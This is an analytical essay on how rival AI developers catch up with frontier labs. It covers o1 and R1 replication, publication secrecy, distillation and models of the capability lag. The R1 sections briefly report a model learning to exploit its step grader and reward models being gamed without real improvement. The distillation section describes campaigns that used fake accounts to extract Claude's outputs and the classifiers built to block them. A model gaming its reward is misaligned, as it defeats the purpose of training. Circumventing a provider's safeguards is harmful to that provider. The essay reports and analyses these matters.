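Post-training data has plausibly become a higher barrier, but this is less well documented. Developers of GPT-3-like models in 2022 didn't need expert-written reasoning problems or simulated computers. Epoch AI expects later developers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning, even if they can train on a rival's outputs. But there are no public figures on how the cost of a good set of environments has changed, and SemiAnalysis's account is more than a year old.

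Some of this work is also becoming public. The Allen Institute released its reinforcement-learning data and code for mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss project that has published its post-training data and software. These releases help most with tasks that a program can check or another model can grade in one step. A developer that wants a model to work for hours in a company's software still has to build or buy much of the training material, and if it has no customers, it lacks customer records, which it can't download.

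## How much can rivals learn from a result whose method is withheld?

A developer can keep its data and methods private and still announce what its model can do. Rivals then learn that the result is possible, and often roughly how the developer achieved it. With luck, they may also get the exact recipe or a list of approaches that failed.

### How a hint shortens a search

Suppose a team has ten equally promising directions, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. The right one is equally likely to be at any position in the testing order, so the team expects to search for (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 months. A hint that narrows the list to two directions cuts this to (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 months.

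| What the team knows | Directions left | Expected search |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten works | 10 | 5.5 months |
| Three of the ten don't work | 7 | 4 months |
| Roughly how it works | 2 | 1.5 months |
| The exact recipe | 1 | 1 month |

Before anyone has succeeded, the team doesn't know that any of the ten works. If it puts the chance at 50%, it should expect to spend 7.75 months trying. A team that values success at twelve months of work wouldn't start, because a 50% chance of success is worth only six months to it. Once a rival announces the result, the same team can expect to spend 5.5 months to get a success worth twelve. This fits Cottier's view that publicity about GPT-3's abilities helped later developers more than anything else.

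Even an unreliable hint is useful. If the two suggested directions include the right one 80% of the time, and the team otherwise has to go through the remaining eight, the expected search is:

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (2 + 4.5) = 2.5 months

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, while OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12%. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The announcement also included several complete chains of thought.

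OpenAI didn't disclose how it rewarded o1, what questions it used or how large the model was. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that they could find out how many tokens a chain of thought contained but couldn't read them. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on it.

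Rivals therefore knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, but not what to reward. A developer could reward the final answer alone, or it could train a second model to grade every step and perhaps use that model to search through a tree of possible next steps. Public clues pointed to grading steps and searching. In 2023 OpenAI had published a well-known paper on grading each step, and one of its authors, Hunter Lightman, also worked on o1. The o1 announcement mentioned a learned scoring function that picked the best of 1,000 answers. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as a merger of language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which relied on tree search.

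Many outsiders followed these clues. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic attempt that began on the day of the announcement and reported its first results less than four weeks later. The team trained a model to grade steps, built trees of possible solutions and turned them into long texts that included wrong turns and corrections. After training on 327 of these texts, a small model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than after training on direct solutions. The team believed it had decoded the most crucial part of o1 but had no way to check. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 roadmap for reproducing o1, also gave search a crucial role in training.

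### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI announced o1, and its method turned out to be simpler. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with the reasoning first.
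2. A program checked the final answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. A separate reward of equal weight encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended.
3. The program compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely, while limiting how much the model could change.

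The comparison in the third part gives each answer an advantage A:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 answers follow the format but only 4 are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so developers need questions of the right difficulty. The usual method at the time needed a second model of similar size to predict the reward, but DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, does not.

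R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it checked its own work more often. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples during this training, although the pretraining text contained plenty of mathematics and code.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages. The table's last column gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

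| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1 | A fresh start from the base model, with thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | Another fresh start, with 800,000 examples, mostly correct answers from stage 2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
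| 4 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

For general requests, which have no single correct answer, DeepSeek used learned reward models. It used them only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them raised the model's rewards without improving its answers.

R1 roughly matched o1 on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 79.2%) but scored lower on difficult science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, so leaked questions can't be the main reason for R1's earlier score.

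### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek had also tried the two approaches that outsiders favoured, step grading and tree search. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model learned to exploit the grader. Tree search was difficult because a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The model meant to guide the search was also hard to train. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove these approaches can't work. But Moonshot AI, which published its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week, also reported doing without them.

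DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models also failed. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Size can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek also reports success with a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. That model reached 22.3%, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%.

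This kind of information can save more time than the table of ten directions suggests. A team that tests the right method on too weak a model will probably reject it. Suppose the right direction fails in half of its tests, and the team restarts the list after ten failures. On average it wastes one full pass before the successful one, so the search takes 10 + 5.5 = 15.5 months. A warning about model size could save the team ten months.

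### Did the announcement speed DeepSeek up?

The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped DeepSeek, because DeepSeek may already have been working toward the same method. It had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. The R1 paper also mentions experiments on Alibaba's mathematics model "prior to the launch" of o1. That wording could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiments before September 2024, or only that Alibaba released the model before then. If DeepSeek ran them that early, it had found the basic method without OpenAI's announcement.

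DeepSeek would also have had time to do most of the work afterwards. The final training on 512 H800s took 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, less than twelve days together. With the preparation of examples, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That total excludes the pretrained model and the earlier experiments, including the failed ones, so the paper doesn't show how much DeepSeek had to try before it found a method that worked.

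Other companies released reasoning models within months too. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed about two weeks to reproduce the method after the announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so the public dates make OpenAI's lead look shorter than it was. The quick releases could mean that the hint was very valuable, or that several companies were already close. I think the announcement mainly led them to put more people and chips into an idea they already had.

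Estimates of training compute don't help much either. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. This tenfold difference mostly reflects how the two companies trained their base models. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, most of R1's total, and 147,000 GPU-hours would add only about 2 × 10²³ even at the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining. OpenAI's announcement revealed nothing about pretraining, so the difference doesn't measure what DeepSeek gained by going second. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped it independently of the announcement.

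### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4

AlphaFold 2 shows more clearly what a rough description leaves out. This DeepMind program, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, won an international prediction contest in late 2020. DeepMind published the full method in July 2021, on the same day that academics published RoseTTAFold, a program they had built in the seven months since the contest. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew while building it that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, that it used attention, and that its last component handled rotations of the protein consistently. They didn't know the exact architecture, the error measures used in training or the other training methods.

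RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. After DeepMind released its paper and code, an academic project called OpenFold used them to train its own version and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. So the outline was enough to reach about 80%, and the details accounted for roughly the last ten points. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, but the calculation seems to leave out the matrix units of the V100 chips. If RoseTTAFold's training run used those units at the same utilisation, it took about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2's.

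OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test scores but, citing competition and safety, disclosed little about the model except that it was a Transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said were the missing details, including a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed them. A year later Meta reported results comparable to GPT-4's with a 405-billion-parameter model that, unlike a mixture of experts, used all its parameters for every token. If the leak was accurate, Meta caught up without copying the main architectural feature that OpenAI had kept secret.

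### People, rumours and leaks

Employees who change jobs can pass on details that announcements leave out, such as which experiments failed and which warning signs mattered. They aren't allowed to take code or documents, but an employer can hardly make them forget that an approach isn't worth trying. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

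Researchers move in both directions, however. Epoch AI mentions some who went from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, but notes that many others leave universities for richer companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A developer with little money therefore has trouble hiring the people whose knowledge it needs most, and may lose the researchers it already has.

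Rivals also learn through conversation and rumour, which provide less detail but spread faster. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, two months before the company released it as o1. Researchers from rival companies also meet socially and at conferences. Nobody has measured how much they tell one another, and those who benefit have good reason not to disclose it.

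### How publication changed after GPT-3

Other developers, like OpenAI, have become more secretive since GPT-3. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of this drop may come from changes in its questions.

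Companies have also changed their policies on releasing weights. In April 2026, Epoch AI described Alibaba as keeping its best models closed and showing signs of closing more. Meta, which had called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first and eventually release open versions. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after R1 came out, but may have since returned to closed models.

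A company that releases a model's weights has to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model otherwise, but it can withhold the training methods. DeepSeek disclosed unusually much about R1, including learning rates, batch sizes, the number of questions in each subject and the failed attempts. It also promised the training data, but the paper has "xxx" where the web address should be.

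Companies still have reasons to publish their methods. Researchers build their reputations on published work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish, and outsiders are more likely to believe a result they can check. But the commercial incentives for secrecy are now much larger.

### Why a hint may not be enough

Rivals may struggle to copy progress that depends on a large joint engineering effort. In chip manufacturing, a change that helps one step can spoil several others, so a rival that learns about a single improvement can't simply add it to its own process. Training a large model can be similar. Suppose a system involves ten design choices with two options each. If a team can test each choice separately, it needs about 15 trials on average. If the system works only when all ten are right, the team has to search 1,024 combinations, which takes about 512 trials on average. A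 hint that settles one choice still leaves about 256, which is far too many.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. R1's reward was simple enough to add to an existing model, which probably helps explain why the idea spread so quickly. But a hint is most useful to a developer that has nearly everything else it needs. DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained model and had built software that could generate answers, check them and update the parameters without leaving expensive chips idle for long. Qin and colleagues had the same public information about o1 but started from a model with only 7 billion parameters.

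Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Richer companies can also copy from poorer ones, particularly when the poorer ones publish. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't spared them most of the experimentation. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms in similar technologies increased their research by 10%. It concedes that this isn't directly comparable, but the effect looks too small to offset a tenfold gap.

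A follower with far less compute can trail the leader even if it needs no experiments of its own. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and spends eight on experiments and two on its final run. A follower with one unit could put all of it into its final run, which would still be half as large as the leader's. In practice the follower would have to run some experiments, so the gap would be wider. Epoch AI allows for exceptions when someone discovers a method as powerful as reasoning, since one such discovery can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. But it points out that OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, discovered the reasoning method first.

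## How much do frontier models help those who build competing models?

A developer that sells access to a model helps its rivals even if it publishes nothing about how the model works. Rivals can train their own models on the model's answers (distillation) and use it to write their training software. There is much more evidence about distillation than about help with software.

### Why a strong model's answers are good training data

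A strong model writes out the steps when it answers a hard question, whereas most web pages that answer one give only the result. The customer can ask about any subject, and the answers have none of the menus and advertisements that developers have to filter out of web text.

The alternative, reinforcement learning, takes far more computation when a problem is hard for the model. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Writing 1,000 attempts takes:

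2 × 32 billion × 10,000 × 1,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

On average, this yields one correct answer. If the developer grouped the answers in sixteens, as DeepSeek did for R1, 98% of the groups would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing about the problem from them. Training on a stronger model's solution instead takes 6 × 32 billion × 10,000 operations, about 1/300 as many. The weaker model, called the student, also gets a correction for every token instead of one grade for the whole answer.

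Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers usually see only the teacher's text. Epoch AI calls it inaccurate to use the word for training on that text, but this is now the common usage.

DeepSeek tested the method on its own reasoning model by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers. Epoch AI lists the results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA's science questions:

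| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the students beat versions of the same models with ordinary instruction training. To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and that version solved only 47% of the AIME problems.

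Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on that much text once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 540 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. That would cost roughly $1,100 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of generating R1's answers and of pretraining Qwen, which Alibaba had already paid for.

### Narrow and broad gains

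Distillation saves much more compute on some tests than on others. According to Epoch AI's comparison, the students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. The table shows a similar difference, with the MATH score dropping by 10 points from the largest student to the smallest and the GPQA score by 28. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest student scored only nine points higher. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so their MATH scores are higher than distillation alone would have made them.

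A likely reason is that many mathematics problems require the same few methods, such as checking a result or trying another approach, and a student model can learn these from a limited number of examples. Science questions also require facts. A small model has less room to store them, and a few billion tokens of worked answers contain far fewer of them than trillions of tokens of web text. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch AI describes as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, so the loss may not be noticeable in ordinary conversation.

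Copying also prepares a model less well for long tasks. A student model trained on a teacher model's work mostly sees situations the teacher got into, and few that its own mistakes would create. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will finish a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning across many environments typically requires this kind of large-scale trial and error.

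Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but can't eliminate it. It calls its evidence patchy, and the guess depends heavily on whether models are compared on a few tests or across a wide range of abilities.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies say Chinese developers distil their models on a large scale without permission. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax and only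 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much higher numbers. The table shows Anthropic's own counts, with daily averages that assume the traffic was spread over the whole period.

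| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange is a new training example. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests. Most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned up text it had already collected. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, using network addresses and account data, but outsiders can't check the logs.

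The reports also describe help with reinforcement learning. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and that such campaigns could supply tens of thousands of tasks for a model to practise on. According to the September report, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct software environments from records of coding sessions. If this is accurate, a later developer can get some of its post-training material from a frontier model instead of building or buying it.

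The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report also accuses SenseTime.

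After several US agencies published an advisory on distillation in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Its wide use is hardly disputed. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions prominent early research on reasoning that built on Google's Gemini. Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the use of fake accounts, which the ministry's point about common practice doesn't address.

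The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the resulting models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, but considers it far from the only factor in their progress. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because a model can also pick up such phrases from the many chatbot answers on the web.

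### What the countermeasures achieved

Anthropic first responded by using programs to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightening checks on some kinds of account and sharing information with other companies. It later began showing customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, because the full text is the most valuable part for training. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes further measures from October, including limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and usage caps for repeat offenders. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

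Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for the safety system. These figures come from internal evaluations, and Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the measures will work against new techniques. The company can't count campaigns it fails to detect, so the true reduction could be smaller. It also loses customers because of the measures, and Hindustan Times reports that it might give up about 5% to 7% of its revenue.

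Even a 99% reduction may leave a useful amount of data. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.2 trillion tokens. Removing 99% of them would leave 12 billion, three times what Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. Matching a frontier model of 2026 across many kinds of work surely takes more than that, but Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Losing 99% of the data would therefore harm a student model less if its developer had collected far more than it needed.

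### How much larger would the lag be?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation, the gap between Chinese and American models, usually put at three to six months, could almost double (Hindustan Times). Tom's Hardware puts the gap at nine months if restrictions on distillation slow Chinese developers further. Neither article explains how its figure was calculated. Tom's Hardware also describes new American limits on renting chips in Asia, which took effect at about the same time. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell whether the distillation restrictions or the chip limits caused it.

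ByteDance has decided not to use distillation, which makes it a rough test of how much the technique helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that training on American models would let the company keep closing the gap but make it difficult to overtake the leaders. He acknowledged that forgoing distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Hindustan Times, which reports his remarks, notes that ByteDance has other sources of revenue and can tolerate weaker models for a while. A smaller company that depends on selling its model probably can't. Zhang's admission suggests that distillation matters even to a company with plenty of engineers, but his account doesn't show how many months it saves.

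### Help with engineering

A frontier model can also do some of the engineering that a later developer would otherwise have to hire people for. Writing kernels suits a model because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right numbers and measure how fast it runs. The model can therefore make many attempts without a person reading each one.

Early tests gave mixed results. In February 2025, Stanford researchers published KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks on which the best models matched PyTorch's standard code less than 20% of the time. That month, Nvidia engineers connected DeepSeek-R1 to a program that checked each kernel and reported what was wrong. With this feedback, the model wrote correct kernels for all the tasks in the easiest group and 96% of those in the next, though correct kernels aren't necessarily fast. On MultiKernelBench, a later test that also covered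 Huawei's and Google's chips, models did worse on chips that appeared less in their training data. This limits the models' value for moving code from CUDA to Huawei's CANN, which also has fewer experienced engineers.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests select among them, had made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google's engineers had already optimised most of that code. A newcomer has more to gain, as AMD showed when it sped up DeepSeek's V4-Pro 100-fold, although people wrote the kernels for that speed-up.

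Reproducing published research was harder. On PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, models had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best averaged 21%. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while people with doctoral training in the field reached 41% after 48 hours. Two months later, Meta researchers found that models struggled to reimplement known improvements to the training code of a small language model, even with detailed hints. Newer models are much better than the ones tested, so all these results probably understate how much help a developer can get now.

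More recent evidence comes mostly from accusations. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure for building models, set up reinforcement-learning environments and research architectures. It also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, even developers with large engineering teams found Claude's help useful. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many weeks or chips that help saved them.

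Better code can remove only part of the cost of a training run. If a newcomer with 12,288 GPUs used a model's help to bring the free Megatron-LM up to the GPU utilisation of ByteDance's software, it would need about 25% less chip time but would still have to pay for the other 75%. The savings in staff and months of work could be larger, particularly for a small team that has never run a cluster of that size.

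### Who gets the strongest models first?

Later developers can't use all of a leader's models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it restricts access to its Mythos models everywhere. In the September report, Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil the Mythos models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to write code, but the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is weaker than the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi scores 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware.

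A frontier developer also gets to use its own model before anyone else. If it does so for six months before selling the model, and its research goes 20% faster in that time, it gains 1.2 months on a rival with no comparable model. Once the rival can use the same model, both work 20% faster and the lead stops growing. But if the next model speeds up research by 50%, six months of early use adds three more months to the lead. The rival also needs enough chips to run many copies, which further disadvantages one with less compute.

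Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that frontier companies' gains from using their own models were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects this to change within a few years, and thinks the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. According to Hindustan Times, some researchers at Chinese laboratories worry that if models come to build their successors largely by themselves, this may require sophisticated infrastructure that a company relying on distillation never had to develop.

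## How fast does the cost of catching up fall, and does the frontier move away faster?

The cost of training a program to recognise images from ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues use this example to show how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall. Free software, published methods, better chips and rivals' outputs all lower that cost for later developers. But the most capable models became far more expensive over the same period, so a developer that waits for prices to fall may be unable to afford the models that are at the frontier by then.

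### The access effect and the performance effect

In Pilz and colleagues' model, each gain in efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and increases the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, and a capability that appears once performance passes some threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches the threshold first, then the company and eventually the individual. But every improvement that helps the company also helps the large investor, which is well past the threshold by the time the company reaches it.

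The large investor keeps its lead as long as everyone shares in the improvements, relative budgets stay the same and better performance is still worth having. The last condition sometimes fails. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve and others catch up. Nobody has found a similar limit for general language models.

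The other two conditions mostly do not hold, which favours the leaders. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else, keep many of their methods private and, in the case of Google and Amazon, design their own chips. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into products people already use.

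### A formula for the lag

A simple calculation shows how budgets and efficiency together determine the lag. Suppose capability depends only on how much training a developer can buy. The leader spends B dollars on a run today, and a rival spends B/R. Each year a dollar buys e times as much training as the year before (e is a growth factor here, not the constant 2.718), and both developers multiply their budgets by g. After t years, the rival's run is worth as much as one that would cost this amount today:

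(B / R) × (e × g)ᵗ

The rival matches the leader's original run when this equals B, so (e × g)ᵗ = R, and the lag in years is:

t = ln R / ln(e × g)

With R = 10 and e = 4, for example, the lag is 1.7 years if neither budget grows (g = 1) and 0.9 years if both triple every year (g = 3). Budget growth shortens the lag because the rival's own increased spending helps it reach any fixed target sooner. But the leader's new runs are still ten times as large as the rival's, so a short lag doesn't necessarily mean a small gap in capability.

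The lag stays constant only if the leader's and the rival's budgets grow at the same rate. If the leader triples its budget each year and the rival doubles its own, the rival needs 1.1 years to match today's frontier, and the lag grows by 2.3 months each year.

### How fast efficiency and spending grow

The hardware part of e is easier to estimate. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain per year. Estimates for algorithms vary more. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for a fixed result fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, while Erdil and Besiroglu, who included data up to 2022, found that it halved every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given prediction error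 halved about every eight months. The newest estimate, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), is a 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024.

| Task | Period | Gain from algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
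| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Answering exam questions | 2023–2024 | 3.5-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can get better at exam questions through post-training without predicting web text any better. The size of the training run also matters, because some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of progress from 2012 to 2023 work out to 2.1-fold a year for a large run and 1.3-fold for a very small one.

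Combining the gains from chips with those in the table gives an e between 2.4 and 4.9. The ImageNet example is within this range, because a 200-fold fall over four years averages 3.8-fold a year.

Pilz and colleagues put training costs at about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, which makes g about 2.8-fold a year. Their figures for compute and chips give about the same rate. The compute used for the largest models had doubled every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year, and chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, so spending must have grown about 2.8-fold. They also cite an estimate that large investors double their spending on training only every two years, which is hard to reconcile with the other two results.

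With e = 4 and g = 2.8, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget should be just under a year behind. The lag is 1.9 years at the lowest rates and 0.9 years at the highest.

### What 809 models show

In the MIT study, Mertens and co-authors examined how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods. They collected the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

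 They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

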